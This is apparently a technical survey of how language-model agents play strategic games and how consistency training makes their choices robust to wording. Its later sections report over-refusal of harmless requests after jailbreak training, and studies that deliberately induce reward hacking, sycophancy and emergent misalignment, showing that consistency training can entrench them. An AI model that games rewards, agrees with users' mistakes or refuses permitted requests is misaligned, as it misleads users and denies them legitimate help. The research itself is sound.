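Language models often fail to act on what they have already worked out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested this on three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the main experiment, a model played repeated rounds of a two-player game with two actions, A and B. The prompt listed the payoffs and all past moves. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer. Once the model has inferred that probability, it only has to compare two expected payoffs to find the better action.

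The researchers used two methods to measure what each language model had inferred about its opponent. They asked the model for the opponent's probabilities, and they trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activations just before it answers. They then calculated what the language model would have earned by taking the best action given each estimate.

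In about 95% of 1,000 games, the best action given the probe's estimate had a higher payoff than the model's own play. This figure includes tiny gains, since a model that picks the better action 99% of the time still loses a little, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered only 34% of the distance from random choice to perfect play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have recovered 96% of the rest. The models would also have earned more by acting on the estimates they stated in words, which a program can use without access to the activations.

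Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt gave the models better information and changed their choices a great deal, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

Part of the loss came from the action names. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but B's probability was much lower and varied widely when B was better. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the prompt listed B first, the extra probability stayed with the letter A. A canonical form would leave this bias in place, since it also calls the actions A and B.

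Sobotka and colleagues also rewrote the games as meetings between the chief executives of two firms, based on Lorè and Heydari's prompts, and kept the payoffs and past moves the same. The probes' estimates were still more accurate than the stated ones, but the smaller models became much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy. The test covered only what the models inferred and how they updated it, so it doesn't show whether the story changed their actions.

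Newer models do better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, showed little letter bias. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, favoured B instead of A. Acting on its own stated estimate would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions per player, but in 28.1% of games with three. Sobotka and colleagues tested only GPT-5.4 mini this way, so it is unclear how much a solver would help a stronger model. In small games, though, an exact calculation takes very little computation.

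### Dialogue as a game tree

A solver needs a finite list of actions, but a negotiator can write any sentence. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, dealt with this by having the solver choose among instructions to the language model. Their method has five steps:

1. **List the instructions.** The researchers write a short list for each kind of dialogue, such as "use an assertive tone". Each instruction is an action in the game.
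2. **Build the tree.** At each turn, every instruction opens a branch, and the language model writes a message that is meant to follow it. The model samples its messages, so the tree treats the exact text as a move by chance. The other player then replies in the same way, until the players reach a deal or a limit on the number of messages.
3. **Score the endings.** A language model reads each finished dialogue and works out both players' payoffs.
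4. **Solve the tree.** The solver uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which simulated players play the game many times. At each decision point, the program records how much a player would have gained by switching to another instruction, and shifts probability towards the instructions that would have done better. The output is a probability for each instruction at each decision point.
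5. **Return the result as a prompt.** The code draws an instruction from these probabilities and adds it to the language model's prompt.

Gemp and colleagues tried this in three domains. In debate, two models argued for and against claims such as "breakfast is the most important meal of the day", and a language model scored each side 0 or 1. In meeting scheduling, each player had private preferences over the days of the week, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. In fruit trading, each player had a private basket and private values for each fruit, and their payoff was the change in their basket's value.

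| Domain | What the solver chooses | Gain from adopting the solver's strategy | Gain still available from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Logical, emotional or authority-based argument | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meeting scheduling | Day to propose | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | Tone | 0.038 | 0.009 |

These are averages over 200 generated games. The third column shows how much a player gains by adopting the solver's strategy when both players had been using the uninformative instruction "any". The last column shows how much players could gain by abandoning the solver's strategy when both follow it, which would be zero in an exact Nash equilibrium. The gain in debate is the easiest to interpret, since it amounts to an increase of about 11 percentage points in the chance of scoring 1.

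Both columns compare branches of a tree whose payoffs come from a language model, so they don't show that a player would gain as much in a new conversation. The language model also has to follow the solver's instruction. Gemp and colleagues asked a language model to identify the instruction from the message alone. With messages by the larger of their two PaLM 2 models, it was right 47% of the time in debate (33% by guessing), 43% in fruit trading (33%) and 26% in scheduling (14%). In one case, a model instructed to propose Wednesday wrote that it was open to meeting on Sunday.

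Current models probably follow such instructions far better. If the action is concrete, such as a day or a price, code can also reject any message that doesn't match it, but a tone is harder to check.

Tone doesn't change what is in the players' baskets or what they value, so it can help a player only by changing what the models offer and accept. To the extent that the gain in fruit trading comes from the other model's reaction, the solver is exploiting a framing effect in its opponent, and would gain less against one that ignored tone.

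The result also depends on which instructions are listed. In a variant of the method, a language model proposes new instructions, the program tests them against the current equilibrium and adds the best one, and the solver runs again. One fruit-trading run started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and the first equilibrium gave "submissive" the highest probability. The program then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", and the equilibrium changed with each addition. If the translator lists different instructions for each wording of a dispute, the solver receives a different game each time.

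### Prompted solution steps

The language model can also solve the game itself. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests prompts that lead the model through a solution without an external solver. In simultaneous games, the model works out each player's best reply to every action, then looks for a pair of actions that are best replies to each other. In sequential games, it works backwards from the last move. Across ten small games, the share of runs that reached an equilibrium rose with these prompts from 59% to 71% for Claude 3 Opus and from 78% to 81% for o1, an early reasoning model. The prompts didn't help in the two games where the players had to settle on one of several equally good equilibria. Averaged over four models, success fell from 40% to about 38% in Battle of the Sexes, and from about 48% to 30% in a version of Chicken. When the agents could talk for four rounds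 first, the rates were about 83% and 73%. But talking could also draw agents away from a strategy they had computed correctly. In one sequential game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the equilibrium in all ten runs without discussion and in seven with it.

Since 2024, language models have written more of the game themselves. Gemp and colleagues chose the instructions and the order of turns by hand, whereas in GameInterpreter and in Lehrach and colleagues' experiments the language model wrote the whole game. This lets solvers handle more kinds of disputes, but it also introduces more translation errors. Stronger reasoning models need a solver less in the smallest games. Neither change determines which equilibrium to play when a game has several.

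### Choosing an equilibrium

A solver is only as robust to framing as its rule for choosing among equilibria. Take the earlier game of Chicken with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Swerve** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Suppose a simple solver checks the cells from left to right, starting at the top, and stops at the first equilibrium. It skips the crash and returns the next cell, where the row player dares and the column player swerves. If the translator lists Swerve before Dare, the solver skips the cell where both swerve and returns the one where the row player swerves and the column player dares. The row player gets 7 under the first listing and 2 under the second. Its robustness score is 0, although no language model took part in the decision.

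If two agents both use this solver and each enters itself as the row player, they both dare and get nothing under the first listing, and both swerve and get 6 under the second. A canonical form would make the agents consistent by fixing the order of the actions, but in this game it puts Dare first, so they would crash every time.

The agents can avoid this by choosing the symmetric equilibrium, in which both use the same strategy. Let *q* be the probability that the other driver swerves. The expected payoff is 7*q* for daring and 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) for swerving. These are equal when *q* = 2/3, so each driver swerves with probability 2/3. They collide one time in nine, and each has an expected payoff of about 4.67. Reordering the actions or swapping the drivers leaves this strategy unchanged, and two agents can compute it separately without ending up in different equilibria.

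Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would not be robust, because the total depends on the scale of each player's payoffs. Here this rule picks the symmetric equilibrium, but if the column player's payoffs were ten times larger, it would pick the one in which the column player dares.

A rule that prefers an equilibrium when it is better for every player makes the same choice after payoffs are rescaled. In a Stag Hunt where hunting the stag together gives each player 3 and hunting a hare gives 1, it selects the stag. In Chicken it gives no answer, because no equilibrium is better for both drivers than another. A designer could therefore restrict the solver to symmetric equilibria and have it pick one that is better for everyone, if one exists.

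**Using a shared signal.** If both drivers can see a coin toss, they can use it to decide which of them dares. They then never crash, but each averages 4.5, less than in the symmetric equilibrium. Private instructions from a mediator do better. Suppose the mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only the first driver dares, or only the second does. The mediator then tells each driver only that driver's own action.

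A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so daring yields 7 and swerving would yield 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or swerve. Swerving then yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and daring would yield (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither has a reason to disobey, so they never crash, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. This is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator picks mutual swerving half the time and each of the other outcomes a quarter of the time, the average rises to 5.25, the most that such a signal can give both drivers. But both agents need access to a mediator they trust.

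**Matching random choices.** A safe Pareto improvement compares the outcome of one game with the matching outcome of another. A solver that dares a third of the time in both games gives the same chance of a crash in both, but independent random draws could produce a crash in only one of them. The same chance is enough for principals who care about expected payoffs. To match the outcomes one by one, each agent's code can compute its random draw from a secret number and the canonical table, so that it picks the same canonical action in both games.

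### How hard symmetric equilibria are to find

In larger games, an equilibrium respects a symmetry if it gives the same probability to actions that the symmetry matches. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects all its symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues asked how hard it is to compute an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries:

| Type of game | Difficulty |
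|---|---|
| Any game written as a table | PPAD-complete |
| All players have the same payoffs | CLS-complete |
| Two players with opposed interests (zero-sum) | Polynomial time |
| Symmetries sort the actions into a fixed number of groups | Polynomial time |

In general, requiring an equilibrium to be symmetric doesn't make the worst case harder, because finding any Nash equilibrium is already complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time algorithm. The requirement does make the problem harder when all players have the same payoffs. A solver could otherwise pick the cell with the highest payoff, but finding a symmetric equilibrium is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class that includes the problems gradient descent solves. In two-player zero-sum games, the solver can find a symmetric equilibrium without first finding the symmetries, a step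 that could itself be hard.

Tewolde and colleagues show that requiring both agents to play the same strategy can turn an easy game into a hard one. They start with a symmetric game that is hard to solve and has payoffs between 0 and 1. They then add an action that gives each player −10 if both take it and 2 if only one does. The best equilibria of the new game are easy to find because one player takes the new action and the other does anything else. But two agents that must play the same strategy can't divide the roles this way, so they have to randomise, which requires solving the original game.

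### Costs and opponents

**Computation.** A solver can handle a dispute with a few actions per side almost instantly, but dialogues take much more computation. With four instructions, four turns and one sampled message per choice, the language model has to write 340 messages to build the game tree. To avoid solving every game, Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the solver's choices on 200 games. When players could choose between an agent guided by the network and an unguided one, they chose the guided one at equilibrium about 76% of the time in fruit trading but only 44% in scheduling.

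CFR is used as an equilibrium solver, but outside two-player zero-sum games it guarantees only that the simulated players' average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which describes how they play together. In Chicken, for example, they could end up taking turns to dare, so that each dares half the time. Two real agents that each dared independently with probability 1/2 would crash one time in four and average a payoff of 3.75. A designer should therefore check how much either player could gain by deviating, as Gemp and colleagues did.

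A solver can't correct a payoff that the translator got wrong. In Gemp and colleagues' tests of the larger PaLM 2 model, the average payoff error was 6% to 7% of the possible range. The model also got the payoff's sign wrong in 12% of scheduling cases and 2% of fruit trades. In one unfinished dialogue, it counted a trade that neither player had accepted.

Randomised equilibria are especially sensitive to the other player's payoffs, which the agent knows least about, because each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent between its actions. If the column player gets 1 instead of 0 from a crash, the row player should dare half the time instead of a third of the time, even though its own payoffs are the same.

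**Opponents who don't play equilibria.** An equilibrium strategy is a best reply only if the other player also follows the equilibrium. These are the row player's expected payoffs in Chicken against other opponents:

| How often the opponent swerves | Always dare | Always swerve | Equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.33 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.33 |
| Never | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |

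If the game is repeated, the agent can estimate the opponent's strategy from past moves and have the solver compute the best reply. Ordinary code should count those moves rather than the language model. The models that Sobotka and colleagues studied reacted less and less to new evidence as the rounds went on. The chief-executive story also made the smaller models worse at estimating the opponent's strategy, so an estimate from a language model could bring the framing effect back into the solver's input.

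An opponent can also exploit an agent that adapts. If the opponent always dares, the agent learns to swerve, and the opponent gets 7 every round while the agent gets 2. If the agent keeps to the equilibrium strategy, the opponent's expected payoff is 4.67 whatever it does, so always daring gains it nothing. Bargaining with private information has the same problem. Hua and colleagues warn that their method of inferring the other side's preferences assumes a rational opponent and may be vulnerable to deception.

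A cautious principal may prefer the strategy with the best worst case. In Chicken, that strategy is swerving, which guarantees at least 2, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 1.33. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also has the best worst case.

In a one-off dispute, the agent has no past moves to count, so it needs evidence about similar opponents. For example, most *GT-HarmBench* models play cautiously in Chicken. If the opponent swerves more than two-thirds of the time, the agent's best reply is to dare. But if the other agent's designer relies on the same evidence, both agents will dare.

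## Training the model to choose consistently

Even with a solver, the wording of a dispute can affect its translation into a game. Consistency training instead adjusts the model's weights until equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice, so the finished agent can read an email and decide in a single call. The designer needs explicit games only during training, to make sure the paired descriptions are equivalent.

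### The objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

average of *d*(*f*(*x*, τ₁), *f*(*x*, τ₂))

Here *x* is an input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, *f* is whatever should stay the same, such as the model's answer or its internal state, and *d* measures distance. Training lowers the average distance between the values of *f* for the two presentations.

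Games need one more ingredient because the names of the actions change with the story. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish invariance, where a change to the input should leave the output alone, from equivariance, where it should change the output in a corresponding way. An agent that dares in Chicken should hold firm in an equivalent price dispute, so the objective has to include the map between the two sets of actions:

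loss = *K* + λ × average of D(*p*, *q*), with *q*(*a*) = *p*′(σ(*a*))

The model's choice probabilities are *p* under the first description and *p*′ under the second, and σ(*a*) is the action in the second description that matches *a*. D can be the Jensen–Shannon divergence used earlier to score robustness. *K* grows as the model moves away from the behaviour its designer wants to keep, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. The same formula covers default and surrogate threats, with conceding to one matched to conceding to the other.

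Take the two versions of Chicken that had the same canonical form, and imagine a model that answers like this:

| Description | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Two drivers | Dare, 20% | Swerve, 80% |
| Price dispute | Give way, 20% | Hold firm, 80% |

If the code compares the options by position, the two rows look identical and the loss is zero. The correct map pairs daring, at 20%, with holding firm, at 80%, so D is 0.28.

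Many changes would bring D down to zero. The model could choose the aggressive action 20%, 50% or 80% of the time in both games, or a third of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, or never. Only *K* can decide between them, and a careless *K* decides badly. For simple arithmetic, let *p* and *q* now be the rates of daring and holding firm, and measure both terms with squared differences. If *K* penalises any change from the model's original answers to this pair, training minimises

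(*p* − 0.2)² + (*q* − 0.8)² + λ(*p* − *q*)²

which leaves a gap of 0.6/(1 + 2λ). At λ = 1, the rates are 40% and 60%. At λ = 10, they are about 49% and 51%, so strong consistency pressure produces a coin toss that nobody asked for.

Most methods avoid this by fixing one description as the teacher and applying *K* to unrelated prompts. If the drivers' story is the teacher, its rate of holding firm stays at 20% and only the rate in the price dispute changes. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the log-odds of holding firm is the current rate minus the target, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. One gradient step of size 1 lowers the rate from 80% to 69%, and further steps bring it closer to 20%.

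### Training on the model's own answers

The simplest method that uses a teacher is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Chua and colleagues devised it to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

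The method uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the question, and the wrapped prompt adds a cue that the model should ignore, such as "I like answer A". The researchers fine-tune the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the same answer, word for word, that it gave to the clean prompt, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

On multiple-choice questions, BCT made all the models more resistant to a user's wrong suggestion without lowering their accuracy on questions without a suggestion. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, generally worked less well, which supports using the model's own answers when the aim is to preserve its other abilities.

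Irpan and colleagues also tested BCT on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. On one benchmark, BCT reduced the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely look harmful. The researchers attribute part of this to how they chose the training settings, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help.

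For games, the clean prompt might be a neutral account of a dispute and the wrapped one a hostile email about it. The target answer needs translating, because neither "Dare" nor written reasoning about cars makes sense in a price dispute. Training on the final choice alone is easier. The code should also draw several answers from the teacher for each game. If it keeps only the most likely answer, a teacher that dares 20% of the time produces a student that never holds firm, the equivalent move.

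### Matching internal states

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares what happens inside the network before it answers. Its loss is

average over layers *l* and positions *t* of ‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(clean)‖²

where *h* is the network's internal state at one layer and one position in the text, and *h*₀ is the same state computed with the original weights. Because the clean side never changes, the model can't lower the loss by collapsing both states to the same meaningless point.

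A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on a wrapped prompt while overwriting its internal states with those from the clean prompt. The model resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting the states in a single layer raised the rate to 65%.

ACT matched BCT on sycophancy but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an average of 38% of attacks across two benchmarks still succeeded after ACT, compared with 6% after BCT. However, the model answered 88% of harmless requests after ACT, compared with 76% after BCT. The two methods also change the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the internal states for the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely reduced the loss that BCT trains on. Similar internal states therefore don't guarantee similar answers, so a designer who uses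 ACT still has to measure the model's choices.

Applying ACT to games raises two problems. First, two different stories may share nothing but the final instruction, and Irpan and colleagues matched internal states only on the text that both prompts share at the end, because matching them at every position destabilised training. Second, if both prompts end with "answer 1 or 2" but list the actions in opposite orders, identical internal states lead to the same number and therefore to different actions. The code has to give matching actions the same label before ACT is applied.

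Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two methods with different internal targets. One compares the hidden values in the network's feed-forward layers by the angle between them. The other compares attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, by Jensen–Shannon divergence. They tested both methods alongside BCT and ACT on six problems, and no method was best on all of them. Both new methods beat BCT on sycophancy, but only BCT worked against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful reply for the model to continue.

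In the test most like a negotiation, a user rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers for 20 turns, which tends to make the model's replies sound distressed. BCT brought the distress scores close to zero, while all three internal methods raised them above the untrained model's.

In another test, the prompt contained facts about a historical or fictional figure, and the model had to avoid taking on that figure's personality. The training set mixed 200 such prompts with 200 ordinary instructions, which served as *K*. Even so, matching the feed-forward layers worsened the model's answers when the figure was harmless.

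### Learning from many wordings at once

A game can usually be worded in more than two ways, and a designer may have no reason to trust the model's answer to any one wording over the others. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on the majority answer. The model answers the same question under 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of them produce the same answer, that answer becomes the target for all of them. Otherwise, the method drops the question from training. A second loss term pulls the probabilities for dissenting or unsure wordings towards the average for the wordings that most confidently produced the majority answer.

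Across 11 datasets of classification questions, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average, and accuracy, measured by F1, rose by 8.9%. An earlier method, which pulls the model's output for each wording towards the average across all wordings, slightly lowered agreement, perhaps because the average includes poor wordings. Agreement also rose in 64 of 80 combinations when Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another.

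The vote relies on correct answers being more stable than wrong ones. That is plausible for factual questions, but in some games the right strategy is to randomise. If a model dares a third of the time under every wording of Chicken, swerving is its most likely answer each time, so the vote is unanimous and training eliminates daring. The result can also depend on which wordings the designer writes. If the model answers one way in three business stories and another way in two stories about friends, the business answer wins.

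A broader comparison gives less encouraging results. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several wordings, and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not used in training. Simply training on varied wordings helped, especially when each update used examples in only one wording. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score under the worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36. But with every method, the gap between the best and worst wording stayed at 40–57% of performance.

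An explicit penalty for divergence between wordings added little. The method with this penalty had the lowest divergence of any method for both Llama models on held-out examples of familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested only one method of this type and tuned the weight of its penalty only on the two smallest models, so a better version might do more.

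They also found that different wordings of one example push 57–64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tries to resolve the conflict before each update. If three wordings would move a parameter by +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is a step of 0.33. One of Sadrieh's methods first discards very small changes, then finds the prevailing sign and averages only the changes with that sign, giving a step of 2.5 here. On models where training changed all the weights, merging updates this way nearly halved the variation in an individual example's score across wordings, with little loss of accuracy.

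Sadrieh also found that few wordings were consistently best or worst. On average, 54% of the variation came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples. A bargaining agent might become tougher after a hostile email in one dispute and softer in another. An average over disputes would hide both changes, so the designer should compare wordings game by game.

### Decisions with changing stakes

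These experiments covered sycophancy, jailbreaks and other attacks, or questions with short answers, but not games. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on classic games, and their play then matched a pure equilibrium much more often. However, the training targeted equilibrium play rather than consistency across wordings.

The closest evidence comes from decisions with a single decision-maker. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, turned rows from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, such as a student's marks and circumstances, and asked whether to act. Acting unnecessarily has one cost, *c*₁, and failing to act when needed has another, *c*₂. Acting is best when the probability of the event is at least

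*p*\* = *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

In one case, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, so the risk threshold for offering support is 100/1,100, or about 9%. A model that estimates a 30% risk of dropping out should offer support. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be 91% and the same model should not offer it.

The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times, without mentioning any actions or costs, and averaged the answers. They then presented each case with five pairs of costs and in eight framings, including insurance, betting, trading and plain ratios of losses. They trained each model to give its own earlier probability and choose the action that follows from it. This taught the model to keep its belief and apply the costs correctly, whether or not the belief was accurate.

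The experiments used six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same reply. Training reduced these errors for every model, including on subject areas that were not in the training data. New framings were harder, and when training left out a whole class of them, such as betting and trading, 16–43% of decisions in that class were still wrong.

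Training the models to write out the calculation worked better on familiar framings, where the error rate fell below 2% for the three most accurate models. On unfamiliar classes of framing, though, three of the six models did worse than they did when simply told to reason step by step. They had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of payoff description better than they had learned the general rule.

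Beliefs showed the opposite pattern, transferring better to new framings than to new subject areas. After training, introducing costs no longer shifted the models' stated probabilities much. New framings added at most 0.02 to the remaining shift, while new subject areas doubled or tripled it.

Yamin and colleagues also trained models to notice when a cost was missing, as in the patent dispute between Northgate and Harlow. They replaced one or both costs with irrelevant sentences of similar length. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in 11–43% of cases. Trained models did so in 85–99.7%. The best arrangement used one model to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases. For five of the six model sizes, this pair was right 88–99% of the time.

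### What a game adds

In these decisions, a model should assign an event the same probability when the costs change, because the event doesn't depend on the stakes. In a game, the model has to predict another player's choice, which may well depend on that player's payoffs.

In the patent dispute, the settlement is $100,000 and a trial costs each firm $300,000. If Northgate thinks Harlow will file with probability 1/4, filing beats dropping the claim by $100,000 − $300,000 × 1/4 = $25,000. If Harlow's trial cost falls to $50,000, Harlow does better to file whatever Northgate does. Northgate should then expect Harlow to file with probability 1, which makes filing $200,000 worse for Northgate than dropping the claim. An agent playing Northgate that had learned to hold its beliefs fixed when payoffs change would still file.

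The training set therefore has to include changes in wording that leave beliefs the same and changes in the other player's payoffs that alter them. The targets also have to be probabilities, because a threshold rule always picks one action, while in a randomised equilibrium each player is exactly at the threshold and has to randomise between actions. A solver can supply these probabilities once the designer has decided which equilibrium it should choose.

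Training can also remove labels that players need in order to coordinate. In the coordination scenarios of *GT-HarmBench*, models that saw explicit payoffs matched 85% of the time. If the training code shuffles the labels separately for each player and rewards the model for ignoring them, the rate should fall towards 50%, the rate expected from random choice. The training set should either list the options in the same order for every player in these games or exclude the games.

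### Choosing the teacher

Consistency training copies the teacher's behaviour, so the choice of teacher determines how the agent will play. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, cooperated in almost all the Prisoner's Dilemma stories mentioned earlier but not in the bare tables. With the stories as the teacher, the trained model will cooperate even when it sees a table, while with the tables as the teacher, it will defect even when the story describes patients who would suffer. Both outcomes would get a perfect robustness score.

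Even small rewrites of a game's instructions can change a model's choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares GPT-4o's choices under the original instructions with its choices under a machine-optimised version. Across four sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas with the same payoffs, the rate for one of the three choices that make up a strategy fell from 86–100% to 0–8%, while the rates for the other two changed by at most 10 points. A designer who checked only those two would think that the choice of which version to use as the teacher didn't matter.

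In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues avoided bad teachers by keeping only the pairs in which the model had refused the clean request. For games, the designer can similarly keep only the pairs in which the principal would endorse the teacher's choice. The designer can also compute each target from the payoffs instead of using a teacher, as Yamin and colleagues did. This requires correct payoffs only for the training games, whose payoffs people can check in advance.

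### Constant answers and surface shortcuts

A model that always gives the same answer satisfies the consistency term, just as it earns a perfect robustness score. Pres and colleagues warn of such degenerate solutions, including answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. They recommend combining the consistency term with ordinary training that rewards useful answers, or limiting how much training can change the model.

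Varying the payoffs exposes the shortcut, as the experiment on changing stakes shows. For an event with a 30% probability, the five pairs of costs give thresholds of 91%, 83%, 50%, 17% and 9%. A model that always holds back is perfectly consistent across the eight framings and right for the first three pairs, but wrong for the last two. It would get full reward if the training set included only the first three. The payoff sensitivity measure described earlier would detect the same failure after training. Another warning sign is that the model's rate of conceding or cooperating drifts towards 0% or 100% across games where the right action differs.

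In a less extreme version of the problem, the model learns to ignore too much. After training on many pairs in which a hostile tone makes no difference, it may also overlook a price change in a hostile email. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they did not test for it exhaustively. The natural countermeasure is to add pairs that look almost alike but differ in a payoff, and to give the two versions different targets.

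CoIN, one of the methods in Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison, applies this idea to internal states. It trains the model to make its states more similar for prompts that mean the same thing, and less similar for prompts that look alike but differ in meaning. CoIN separated prompts with different meanings well when the correct answer followed the prompt, as it did in training. But an agent making a choice has only the prompt. With the prompt alone, CoIN did hardly better than ordinary training on varied wordings, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best version of that training.

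To reveal shortcuts of this kind, the test set should include types of framing that are absent from the training set. A model trained on ten emails about prices may handle an eleventh well but fail when the same game appears as a contract clause or a conversation.

### When training entrenches bad behaviour

A model that already behaves badly poses a different problem, because consistency training might make it behave badly everywhere. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They worked in three phases:

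1. **Induce a fault.** Fine-tune a model to misbehave in one of four ways. It might cheat to score well on tests (reward hacking), give harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment), agree with users' mistakes (sycophancy), or judge restaurant reviews by a misleading clue (spurious correlation).
2. **Apply a consistency method.** On new prompts, use one of seven methods to produce training targets from the model itself. BCT and ACT take them from clean prompts. The others use such devices as picking the answer the model is most confident in, or having it revise a draft.
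3. **Train again.** Fine-tune the faulty model on those targets and compare its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after the first phase.

They carried out 602 runs, leaving out cases where the first phase had failed to produce the fault. These are the average changes for ACT and BCT, in percentage points, with 20 runs for each figure:

| Induced fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
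| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods sharply reduced two of the faults, but sycophancy got worse on average. It increased in 18 of the 20 runs with ACT and in 13 with BCT, though the BCT result could be due to chance.

Irpan and colleagues, by contrast, reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. The results differ because consistency training teaches a model to copy its own behaviour on clean prompts. Africa and Mani had trained their models on conversations in which a user gives the correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirms it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, and even their replies to clean prompts often had the same fault. Consistency training taught them to reproduce it. The models that Irpan and colleagues used were rarely sycophantic on clean prompts, so they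 had good behaviour to copy.

The results also depend on the starting model. Averaged over methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Most bargaining agents will start from an instruction-tuned model. Some effects reversed at 70 billion parameters, where consistency training increased reward hacking, but Africa and Mani were able to do only one run per condition at that size.

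It is less clear whether consistency itself caused the changes. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring or comparison. This reduced reward hacking by 7 points and left sycophancy about the same, whereas having the model revise its drafts raised sycophancy by 8 points. They conclude that choosing or refining answers amplifies sycophancy. But ACT and BCT don't choose between candidate answers, so their increases in sycophancy need another explanation. The obvious one is the faulty clean replies. Selecting answers with a separate reward model, which isn't a consistency method, also increased sycophancy and reduced reward hacking.

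Africa and Mani hypothesize more broadly that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens brittle ones. As support, they report that the sycophantic answers of two differently sized models resembled each other far more than their reward-hacking answers did. But this compares two models, so it doesn't show how stable one model's habit is when the wording changes.

Training could entrench a fault in a bargaining agent in the same way. Suppose an agent gives in to 90% of politely worded threats and 50% of hostile ones, and its developers train it to respond to hostile threats as it does to polite ones. If training succeeds, it gives in to 90% of both and gets a perfect robustness score. With the earlier figures for Alice's threat to advertise, her expected gain from a hostile threat rises from $50 to $170.

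## Comparing prompts, translation and fine-tuning on equivalent threats

The experiment on paired threats by Oesterheld and colleagues compares changing an agent's prompt, its input and its weights on one task. The agent is given the surrogate goal of preventing a threatener from burning the threatener's own money. It should give in to a threat to burn money (a surrogate threat) exactly as often as it gave in to the equally costly default threat before it had this goal. If it originally gave in to a default threat 25% of the time, it should also give in to the matching surrogate threat 25% of the time. The researchers didn't try to make the original rate sensible for the user.

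### The scenarios

GPT-4 wrote the 101 scenarios. Human reviewers then checked each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, David runs a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants him to buy an expensive entry in its online directory. David knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread damaging rumours about his business. In the default threat, ScamCo will spend that sum on rumours unless he pays. In the surrogate threat, it will burn the same sum of its own money unless he pays. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, in which the threatener would spend the sum on something neither side cares about.

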